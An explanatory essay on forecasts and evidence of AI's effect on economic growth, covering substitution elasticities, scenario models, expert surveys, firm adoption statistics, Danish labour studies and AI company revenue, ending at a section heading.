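If tasks cannot replace one another at all, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, like ingredients in a recipe. The same workforce now covers 70% of the tasks, so it can do 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, times as much of each. Output rises by 43% and then stops, however good the machines get. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms can use the free tasks a little more lavishly and economise on the others, and the limit rises to 1.43 squared, or about 2.04. With an elasticity of 1 or above there is no limit, because enough of what is free can always make up for what is scarce. For an elasticity σ below 1, the general rule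 is:

maximum output = original output × (1 − share of tasks that become free)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

The next table shows what happens on the way to that limit, as the cost of the same 30% of tasks falls. Output starts at 1.

| Fall in the cost of 30% of tasks | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| 90% | 1.37 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
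| 99.9% | 1.43 | 1.99 | 7.9 |
| 100% (free) | 1.43 | 2.04 | No limit |

Hulten's theorem works for small changes because the elasticity makes almost no difference, as the first row shows. It fails for large changes because it weights every improvement by the tasks' initial share of spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 90% fall in cost shrinks that share from 30% to 12%, so further improvements add much less. Economists who measure the gain in logarithms, as Anthropic did in its first estimate, get the figures in the right-hand column whatever the true elasticity is. Those who multiply the share by the percentage saving, as Acemoglu did, would get a gain of 30% for tasks that become free, which is too low even in the worst case.

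The shrinking share is one half of Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Performing a string quartet takes the same number of players and the same amount of time as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in jobs where productivity has risen sharply. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and work whose productivity is hard to raise takes up a growing share of spending. In the same way, as AI gets better at some tasks, the other tasks make up more of the economy.

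The same rule also supports the optimists. With an elasticity of 0.5, making half of all tasks free multiplies output by up to four, and making 90% free multiplies it by up to 100. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, so AI's effect could be modest for years and enormous later.

*GATE*'s default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61, at which free labour on 30% of tasks would raise output about 2.5-fold. An economy growing at 20% a year grows that much in five years. Extra investment would raise this limit on output, but such growth can last only if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

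Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti modelled this process in a 2026 paper, with AI doing a growing share of tasks, including inventing new ideas. They call the tasks that hold back total output "weak links". According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), they fitted the model to several decades of past automation and then simulated the future under different assumptions. In some runs growth passes 20% and keeps rising without limit, while in others it continues as usual.

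Past automation is the best available evidence on weak links, but it may be a poor guide to AI. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that a growth economist would have recognised every part of the model ten years ago. In particular, the model assumes that new ideas improve every task in the same general way. If researchers could aim AI at whichever tasks were slowing the rest, the weak links would strengthen faster than they did in the past. This objection is good where the bottleneck is technical, such as slow laboratory work, but weaker where people want a human to do the job or the law requires one.

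The results depend heavily on the elasticity, but nobody knows it well. The usual value of 0.5 traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other studies have found values above 1. Even a good estimate from past data would only describe how firms responded to moderate changes in cost, because firms have never been able to reorganise around tasks that cost almost nothing.

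### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Until recently, modest and explosive forecasts came from different models. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, produced both from a single model. Anton Korinek co-wrote the paper behind the 18% figure, and Charles Jones co-wrote the work on weak links. Their model for the Anthropic Institute covers the US up to 2030, with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. Three of its five inputs on production resemble those of the exposure formula: the share of tasks that AI can affect, how often people use it on them, and how much it lowers the cost each time. The other two are how often AI replaces the worker instead of helping, and how many new tasks for people appear for each one automated.

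The second column below shows the share of human work that AI performs, which is the share of tasks affected multiplied by the rate of use. The fourth column shows the GDP gain spread over the six years from 2024, the model's starting point.

| Scenario | Work done with AI in 2030 | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Average points a year | GDP growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | 0.3 | Under 2.5% |
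| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 1.3 | About 4% |
| Extreme | 30% | +32% | 4.8 | 15% |

The last two columns differ so much in the extreme scenario because nearly all the change comes after 2027. The 15% and 4.8-point figures both describe that scenario.

GDP also rises much more than productivity. In the substantial scenario, TFP is only about 3% higher in 2030, close to what the exposure formula would give, while GDP is 8.3% higher. Most of the difference comes from capital. When software takes over a task, the worker can do something else, so the economy has both the worker's labour and the new equipment. Firms want more equipment, which raises the return on it, so people invest more. The size of this effect depends on the assumption that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what it costs to rent. If investors respond more weakly, GDP rises less and average wages may fall.

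In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income also falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five people in what the paper calls cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, is unemployed.

The model leaves out several things that could raise or lower its results. It includes no advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Faster research adds well under 1% to productivity in every scenario, because the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. It also omits recessions, policy changes and any fall in spending by people who lose their jobs. Acemoglu and other economists commented on a draft, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists reviewers' objections that remain open. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others felt that the modest one understates what the data already show,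 and more than one argued that AI could speed up technological progress by more than the model allows.

Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios, but they asked 10,980 US adults how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it. The typical answers put the economy close to the substantial scenario, and about a tenth of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme one. Most respondents do not work on AI, so their guesses are better evidence of public expectations than of what the economy will look like in 2030.

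### Five assumptions and a $300,000 bet

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) make the fullest recent case against double-digit growth. They think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline.

Moll and Imas suggest thinking about future income levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7% a year, which would be remarkable for a rich country. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10% to 15%, and others at AI companies have suggested higher rates. Moll and Imas suspect that people who see rapid change at work assume the rest of the economy will change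 as fast.

They agree that a textbook model can produce a growth explosion from innocent-looking inputs. In their view, it does so only if five assumptions all hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, instead of on messy jobs, personal services or goods that need scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
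4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy a lot of economic value.
5. Technology itself improves explosively because AI automates research and development.

The second objection, and the hardest to dismiss, is Baumol's cost disease applied to consumer spending. As software gets cheaper, a household may spend the savings on childcare, restaurant meals or a house in a good location. AI could raise people's welfare a great deal while most of their money goes to sectors it has barely improved.

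The third has had less attention from growth economists. If machines take most jobs, the people who lose their wages will have less to spend, and demand could collapse. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas notes that every forecast in Cunningham's collection is positive, and reports not having seen such a collapse considered in the papers behind them. Growth models usually rule it out by assuming that households invest whatever they don't spend. That assumption is reasonable over decades, but much less safe over a few years of mass layoffs.

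But the claim that all five must hold is too strong. Moll and Imas cite the Anthropic Institute's model as support because only its extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth. In that scenario, though, growth reaches 15% even though AI does less than half of cognitive work and no physical work, and faster research contributes almost nothing directly. So a year or two of double-digit growth requires AI to improve very quickly, which Anthropic thinks would probably take AI systems that improve themselves, but it doesn't require automation of the whole economy or explosive technological progress in every field. The five assumptions look much closer to necessary for double-digit growth that lasts decades.

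Benjamin Moll has also bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026) sets out the terms, which five people agreed to in August. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count, and the population figure includes only humans. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against them and Andrew Ho $200,000, while Imas did not take part.

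At odds of four to one, both sides break even if the chance of fast growth is 20%. MacAskill could therefore think he will probably lose and still consider it a good bet. He and his partners may need the chance to be somewhat higher than 20%, because they would collect in a world where everyone was richer and the money mattered less. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on an economics blog, sides with Moll but treats the disagreement as genuine on both sides.

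The threshold is also higher than the one implied by the question in the title of Moll and Imas's article. If GDP per person grew by 12% a year from 2027 to 2033, Americans would be 2.2 times as rich and Moll would still win. A win for him would be evidence against the most dramatic forecasts, but it would not show that growth had stayed in single digits.

The terms contain no arguments, so the best replies to Moll come from other people who take fast growth seriously. In Asterisk's 2023 debate *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu responded to the objection that such growth has no precedent. He argued that growth is far faster today than it was before the industrial revolution, and that farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them, so growth has accelerated roughly tenfold before. Poorer countries have also grown at double-digit rates many times while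 catching up with richer ones.

These precedents show that growth is not fixed at 2%, but they are weak evidence about 2033. The earlier accelerations took generations, and countries that catch up can copy existing technology and methods. Even for those countries, 30% a year would be unprecedented, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, describes a precedent that points the other way. In the late 1960s, education was expanding fast and engineers were using computers to design better computers, so an economist could sensibly have predicted that growth would double. Instead, US growth slumped after 1970. But the computers of 1970 could replace few workers, and the case for explosive growth depends on machines that can replace nearly all of them.

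### What economists and forecasters expect

In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, with co-authors at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, published the most detailed survey of these views. It covers 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The median forecast for US growth to 2030 was about 2.5% a year in every group, slightly above the 2% that official forecasters typically expect.

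Respondents also gave forecasts for a scenario of rapid AI progress. In this scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability, and robots can work in any home or factory. Even so, the median growth forecasts are barely outside the historical range.

| Group | Growth to 2030, rapid AI progress | Growth in 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
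|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' figures look very low for the world they were asked to imagine. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2% for 25 years would make the economy about 1.44 times as large as it would otherwise be. By the rule above, making just 30% of tasks free could produce the same gain, even if no task could replace another. An economist who expects no more than this from machines that outperform people at most things has to believe that firms would take decades to use them, or that something else would cancel much of the gain.

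Economists who expect slower growth most often argued that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some thought that large numbers of people would stop working, and the median economist expected labour force participation to fall from about 62% now to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. These are good reasons to expect less growth than a simple model predicts, but they probably don't justify a figure as low as 3.5%, since an AI that can do most human work could also help firms to adopt it.

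The survey took about eight hours to complete, so the answers are probably more considered than most. But the researchers contacted 4,866 experts and kept the answers of only 121. The economists among them were younger and more often European than those invited, though correcting for experience and region made little difference. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a forum post from 2026, argues that cautious people should trust trends in AI test scores and revenue more than the institute's surveys. Those trends are better evidence about how capable AI will be, but they are much less informative about what happens to GDP once capable AI arrives, which is what the forecasters were least certain about. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist's 80% range for annual GDP growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%.

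### Do the two sides disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham, who collected the forecasts, has argued that the two camps mostly share the same economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. The survey suggests otherwise, because beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI explained more of the variation in experts' long-run forecasts than beliefs about the pace of progress did. Differences within each group were also larger than differences between groups.

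That finding probably overstates how much of the dispute is about economics. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030, but the long-run forecasts extend to 2050. Two people who accept the same scenario can still disagree about how much AI will improve over the following 20 years, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economic effects. The survey also included few people who expect growth of 20% or 30%, so it explains the spread among mainstream experts better than the gap between them and the AI companies.

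That wider gap involves questions about AI, such as whether robots will soon do physical work as well as people, and about the economy, such as how quickly firms will buy them and what customers will do with the money they save. The Anthropic Institute's model keeps the economics fixed and varies mainly what AI can do and how much people use it. Its estimates range from 0.3 to 4.8 extra percentage points of growth a year. Changing the elasticity while holding AI's abilities fixed can matter just as much. In the example where 30% of tasks become free, the gain was 43% with one elasticity and unlimited with another.

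Debate has not brought the camps closer. In a 2022 tournament described in Asterisk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median AI expert said 25%. Participants then read each other's reasoning and were rewarded for predicting the other side's answers. The AI experts' median stayed at 25%, while the superforecasters' fell to 2.5%. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments and still did not converge. Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people sensibly stay close to their initial beliefs.

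## Surveys of firms and workers: wide use, small reported effects

Published estimates of the share of businesses that use AI differ widely, even though present use should be easier to measure than growth in 2050. At the end of 2025, the US Census Bureau put the share at 18%. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found 69% in a survey of executives in four countries, and they cite 88% from the consulting firm McKinsey. They note that estimates differ by more than a factor of ten across recent studies, although part of that range comes from comparing different years.

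The Census figure has since risen to 25.0% in the latest data, and 28.2% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Use was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. In the spring their predictions had been almost exactly right, according to a US government working paper reported by TechInformed, so adoption seems to have sped up during 2026.

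### Why adoption rates run from 18% to 88%

Small changes in a survey question can greatly change the answers. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed this phrase to "in any of its business functions" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its adverts might have answered no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that measured adoption rose from about 10% to about 18% after the change, and more than doubled in manufacturing.

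The Bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains in brackets that this means AI. The 25.0% figure probably includes answers to that version, and nobody knows yet whether the new name affects how people answer.

Yotzov and colleagues instead gave executives a list of technologies that included text generation, visual content, machine learning for data or images, robotics and autonomous vehicles. They counted a firm as a user if it ticked any of them. Only 41% of firms used language models to generate text, so many of the 69% counted as users only because of other technologies, some much older than ChatGPT.

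Estimates of AI use also depend on how surveys weight firms. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts every firm once, so it mostly describes small firms. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employ 56%. Large firms also use AI more. In October 2026 the Census rate was 41% for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 24% for those with fewer than 50. Yotzov and colleagues weighted three of their four national surveys by employment, so their 69% is closer to the share of workers whose employer uses AI than to the share of firms that use it.

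Such differences in sampling and weighting do not seem large enough to be the main reason the surveys disagree, although a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), suggests that they are. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), weighted the Bureau's own survey answers by employment, and the rate of AI use rose from 18% to 32%. Among US executives in the four-country survey, the rate was 78%, also weighted by employment. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%, which leaves 46 for other causes.

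One of these is who fills in the form. About a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI, and others may answer no because they haven't heard that it does. Most respondents in the executive surveys are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, who should know more about the firm as a whole. But Allen points out that senior managers may also feel pressure to report using AI to make the firm more efficient.

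Yotzov and colleagues stress that their US and UK respondents are unpaid and that staff verify their identities by telephone. This is an advantage over paid online panels, where one study found that up to 80% of people claiming to belong to a rare group were impostors. But it can't explain the gap with the Census survey, which doesn't pay its respondents either.

McKinsey's figure is the highest because its definition is the easiest to meet. An organisation counts if a respondent reports regular AI use in at least one business function, so a multinational can count because of a single marketing team. The respondents also tend to work for large organisations. In the 2026 survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Nearly nine in ten respondents again reported use, but this result is much more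 informative about large companies than about the typical business.

Payment records don't rely on people's memory, but they have other problems. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Ramp's customers may well differ from other firms. The measure also includes any firm with one small subscription but leaves out firms whose staff all use free chatbots.

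| Share using AI | Whom the figure covers | What counts as use | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | US firms, each counted once | Any business function, past two weeks | December 2025 | Allen |
| 32% | US firms, weighted by employment | Any business function, past two weeks | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| 69% | Firms in four countries, mostly weighted by employment | Any AI technology on a list | November 2025 to January 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
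| 78% | US firms, weighted by employment | Any AI technology on a list | November 2025 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| 88% | Organisations in McKinsey's survey | At least one business function | 2025 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| 55.9% | US businesses in Ramp's data | A payment for AI that month | September 2026 | Benaich |
| 41% | US workers | Any generative AI at work | November 2025 | Allen |
| 12% | US workers | Generative AI at work every day, past week | November 2025 | Allen |

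The last two rows come from the same survey of workers, and the share using AI is much lower when only regular use counts. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found a similar difference in the third quarter of 2026. In that survey, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily, up from 8% in mid-2025.

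How much people use AI matters more for a growth estimate than whether they have tried it, and the surveys agree fairly well on the amount of use. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all. US employees averaged 1.8 hours, counting those who used none. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow", because generative AI has reached most occupations but fewer than half of the workers in most of them use it. The 18% and 88% figures are therefore both compatible with an economy that does only a few per cent of its work with AI.

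### Nine in ten executives see no effect yet

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 89% said AI had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% said the same about the number of people they employed.

To average the answers, the team counted a small effect (less than 5%) as 2.5% up or down, and a large one as 7.5%. The average productivity gain comes to 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year.

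The same executives expect much more from the next three years. A quarter expect a small gain and 12% a large one:

0.25 × 2.5% + 0.12 × 7.5% = 1.5%

The few who expect a loss bring the average down to 1.4%, or nearly 0.5 points a year. US executives expect 2.25%, or about 0.7 points a year. This US figure is within the OECD's range for the country and about half of Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points, although the executives' forecast stops around the start of 2029. Executives across the four countries also expect AI to reduce employment by 0.7% and raise output by 0.8%.

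More than half of the expected gain comes from the 12% of firms that foresee a large effect, and the survey doesn't record how large. If those firms gained 15% on average instead of the assumed 7.5%, the overall figure would be about 2.3%. The average also leaves out firms that don't exist yet, which may be the ones that use AI most effectively. On the other hand, sales that one firm wins from another raise its sales per employee but add nothing to the economy.

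As evidence that executives can predict such things, Yotzov and colleagues compare past sales forecasts with actual sales. Firms whose forecasts of sales growth were ten percentage points higher than others' went on to grow about five points faster. The forecasts are clearly informative, but they exaggerate differences between firms and cover only total sales over one year. Predicting how much of a future rise in sales will be due to AI is harder, and the executives have no track record of doing so.

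In a survey of about 3,000 US workers, the average respondent thought that AI would raise productivity at their employer by 0.9% over three years and employment by 0.5%, while US executives expected a 2.3% gain in productivity and a 1.2% fall in employment. Executives are probably the better guide to employment because they make the hiring decisions, but employees may know more about how much AI helps with their work.

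Businesses' answers to the Census Bureau about employment so far match the executives'. In the supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% reported an increase, and 2.0% reported a decrease.

### When finance chiefs' own answers disagree

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects. The researchers surveyed 734 finance executives, mostly in November and December 2025, and measured the gain from AI in two ways.

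One was to ask directly how AI had changed output per worker over the past 12 months. Executives chose from bands such as "1 to 5%" or "5.1 to 10%", and the researchers used the middle of each band. The average perceived gain was 1.8%. The other was to ask separately how AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtract:

implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

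If a finance chief says that AI raised output per worker by 1 to 5% but made little or no difference to revenue or staff numbers, the perceived gain is recorded as 3% and the implied gain as zero. Enough executives gave answers like these to bring the average implied gain down to 0.6%, a third of the average perceived gain. The median firm reported no gain on either measure in 2025, so the gains in both averages came from a minority of firms.

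Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delayed revenue, along with quality improvements that revenue doesn't yet capture. Staff may do a task faster but use much of the time they save to learn and experiment, so the extra revenue comes later. As support, they note that the implied gain executives expected for 2026 was about as large as the perceived gain for 2025. Both average 1.8% in their internet appendix, which is what a one-year lag would produce.

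The 2026 figure was a forecast, which weakens this evidence. The same executives expected the perceived gain to rise to 3.0% in 2026, which would leave the gap at 1.2 points. A lag would explain a constant gap if the gains keep growing every year, but so would a tendency to overrate AI's effect on productivity. Asking the same firms what happened in 2026 would help separate the two explanations.

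The gap could also arise without any delay. If competition forces firms to pass on their savings as lower prices, each worker produces more without bringing in more revenue, and the perceived figure is nearer the truth. The implied figure is nearer if staff use the time they save to work at an easier pace. Executives may also be thinking of a single task, such as a report that took an hour instead of a day, rather than of everything the firm produces.

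Even the 0.6% may overstate the gain to the economy. The firms with the largest implied gains tended to be those that invested in AI to improve products or reach customers. Unlike better products, which benefit everyone, better marketing may just take customers from a rival. Revenue also has to cover the cost of a firm's supplies and services, including its AI subscriptions, so it can rise without an equal rise in value added.

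The two surveys also gave different results, even though the Atlanta Fed helped run both at about the same time. Among US executives in the four-country survey, 91% saw no effect on productivity in three years, while at least a quarter of the finance chiefs perceived a gain of 1% or more in a single year. The difference probably comes largely from the questions, since one survey asked about sales per employee and the other about output per worker. When Baslandze and colleagues calculated productivity from revenue and employment, fewer than a quarter of their firms had any gain, which is closer to the four-country result.

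Low spending makes small effects easier to believe. The median firm among the 734 had 118 employees and spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025. It expected to spend $35,000 in 2026, or roughly $300 per employee, mostly on subscriptions and services. Firms that had invested in AI reported implied gains one percentage point higher than those that hadn't, though some of that difference may arise because better-run firms invest sooner.

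McKinsey asks about profit instead. In *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of respondents said AI had affected their organisation's operating profit, a share that had hardly changed since the previous year, even though nearly nine in ten organisations used AI. Profit is a poor measure of productivity because competition can pass the whole gain to customers or workers, leaving profits unchanged. But a technology that transformed most large companies would probably affect their profits, so the figure suggests that few had made much progress with AI by mid-2026.

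### From hours saved to a share of GDP

Workers can report how long their own tasks take, which executives rarely see. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed a national sample of Americans about generative AI since August 2024. Their survey found that 41% of workers were using it in November 2025. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), they reported that users had saved 5.4% of their working hours in the previous week, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

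Most workers had not used AI that week, so the saving across the whole workforce is much smaller:

share of all hours saved = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours that it saves

With about 26% of workers using generative AI, the time saved comes to 1.4% of all hours worked. Bick, Blandin and Deming used a standard model of production to estimate that this had raised productivity by 1.1%. Their August 2025 update, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, raised the estimate of hours saved to 1.6% and found that AI may have increased productivity by as much as 1.3% since ChatGPT appeared. Over nearly three years, that is a little under 0.5 points a year, more than four times what Yotzov and colleagues calculated from executives' answers.

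The hours saved are at least consistent with how much people use AI. If the average employee uses it for 1.8 hours a week and saves 1.6% of a 40-hour week, each hour with AI replaces about an hour and 20 minutes of ordinary work. That is a modest speed-up, far below the fivefold speed-up Anthropic estimated from Claude's conversations.

Workers have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and trials that timed people found that their guesses can be badly wrong. The calculation also assumes that saved time becomes output. An accountant who finishes the monthly accounts two hours early might start on another client's, but might also check the figures more carefully, answer email or go home. If half of the saved time went into extra work of the same value, the 1.3% would fall to about 0.65%. The 1.3% is therefore better read as an upper limit on what those time savings could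 have added, if workers reported them correctly.

### What Danish payroll records show

Official records can test some of this without relying on opinions about what AI has done. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard chose 11 occupations in which chatbots were likely to be useful and surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. They then linked the workers' answers to administrative records of their pay and hours, and compared how these changed for users and non-users after chatbots arrived.

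The researchers found no significant effect on pay or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working hours on average, but almost none of that saving led to higher pay.

These results are stronger evidence about pay than about productivity. A salaried employee who gets 3% more work done will often have the same recorded pay and hours, at least for a year or two. So the time savings that American workers report could be real, even though the Danish records show no resulting rise in pay or fall in hours in the occupations where both should have been easiest to find. The records end in 2024, before most firms had AI agents that could carry out long tasks.

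A later study from Denmark's central bank, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), reached a different result for employment. It followed the monthly payrolls of firms that first used AI in 2023. Relative to firms that had not adopted AI, their employment was 6% below its earlier path two years after adoption and 11% below it by late 2025. The gap came entirely from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, and from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Wages did not change.

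The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Humlum and Vestergaard measured the use of chatbots up to 2024, while Bonin and colleagues followed firms that used any kind of AI and had another year of data, during which the gap grew. A hiring slowdown also has little effect on the pay and hours of people who already have jobs. Bonin and colleagues found no visible effect on total Danish employment because the small firms that adopted AI employ few people.

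They compared each firm with its own earlier trend, because adopters differ from other firms in size and in the work they do. This comparison could overstate AI's effect. Small firms may be more likely to try new technology when they are growing unusually fast, and such growth tends to slow anyway, so a firm like that would fall below its earlier trend even if AI had no effect. But hiring fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, where employment was 25% below trend, compared with 7% elsewhere, and an ordinary slowdown would not obviously produce that pattern. AI therefore probably explains some of the 11% decline, though perhaps not all of it.

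### How small an effect a survey can miss

A productivity gain of 1% in a firm with 100 employees equals the output of one extra person. Sales at such a firm may rise or fall by several per cent in a year because of a new customer, a price change or a competitor's mistake. The finance chief can't observe how the firm would have done without AI, and is unlikely to notice a 1% gain, let alone attribute it to AI.

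The options on the form make this worse. An executive who suspects a gain of half a per cent has to choose between "no impact" and an option that covers everything up to 5%, and many will choose "no impact". If the 89% of firms that chose "no impact" had each gained 1%, the average gain would be about 1.2% instead of 0.29%, close to the 1.3% that Bick, Blandin and Deming calculated from hours saved. The executives' answers are therefore too coarse to show that the workers' estimates are wrong.

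Managers may also be unaware of some AI use. Early workplace surveys found that many employees used chatbots without their employer's knowledge or approval. Allen doubts that this still explains much of the difference between adoption rates, since so many executives now report that their firms use AI. But hidden use could distort estimates of AI's effect. If a salesperson uses a chatbot to write better proposals without telling her manager and wins more orders, the revenue appears in the firm's accounts, but the manager will credit her rather than AI.

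Larger effects would be much harder to overlook. If AI had raised productivity at the typical firm by 1.5 points a year for three years, the total gain would be more than 4.5%, and it is hard to believe that nine in ten executives would have noticed no effect. Federal Reserve economists reviewed a wider range of evidence, most of it available by June 2026, and also judged the effect on US productivity to be small so far (Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). The surveys are consistent with a total gain of between almost nothing and about 1.5% up to the end of 2025.

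Asking the same questions repeatedly should be more informative than any single round, because many survey biases stay roughly constant and so distort the level more than the change. Yotzov and colleagues have surveyed UK executives twice, in early 2025 and around the end of 2025. Between the two rounds, the productivity gain executives expected over the next three years rose from 1.5% to 1.9%, and the expected loss of employment rose from 0.8% to 1.4%. The team plans to run the surveys twice a year from 2026. If AI's effects are growing quickly, the share of executives who report no impact should start to fall well below 89%.

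## Estimates from revenue, computing and prices: a small sector growing very fast

AI sales measure what firms paid for AI, whereas surveys record what executives believe it has done for their firms. A company that keeps paying for AI presumably expects to get at least that much back, so total sales are a rough minimum for what AI is worth to its buyers. This method doesn't require anyone to guess how long a task would have taken without AI.

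Anthropic's contracts strengthen this argument. The company published its accounts in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Few seem to be leaving, as the number of customers paying at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. Some of these customers may still be experimenting, though $100,000 is a lot to spend on a trial.

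### What OpenAI and Anthropic sell, as a share of GDP

Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Together they total about $131 billion, or 0.4% of the roughly $32 trillion US economy. Both companies also sell abroad, so American buyers' spending is a smaller share. The total is about 0.1% of world output.

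An annualised figure projects recent sales over a whole year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. When sales are rising fast, the result is well above the revenue recorded in the accounts. Anthropic's actual revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year.

The growth of AI revenue is much more impressive than its size. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it was twelve times as high as a year earlier. At an annual rate, that is an increase of $62 billion from a single company, or about 0.2% of US GDP.

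But Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The third quarter was also the first in which Anthropic added fewer dollars of revenue than in the quarter before, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Another year at 47% a quarter would still take sales from $68 billion to about $315 billion, or 1% of US GDP, but Anthropic warns investors that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

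OpenAI's annualised revenue barely changed in October and November. Forlini attributes this partly to a poorly received model and describes strong competition from Anthropic and Google. When customers switch to a rival, OpenAI loses sales even though those customers use no less AI, so one company's revenue can be a misleading measure of demand across the sector.

### How $70 billion became $50 billion

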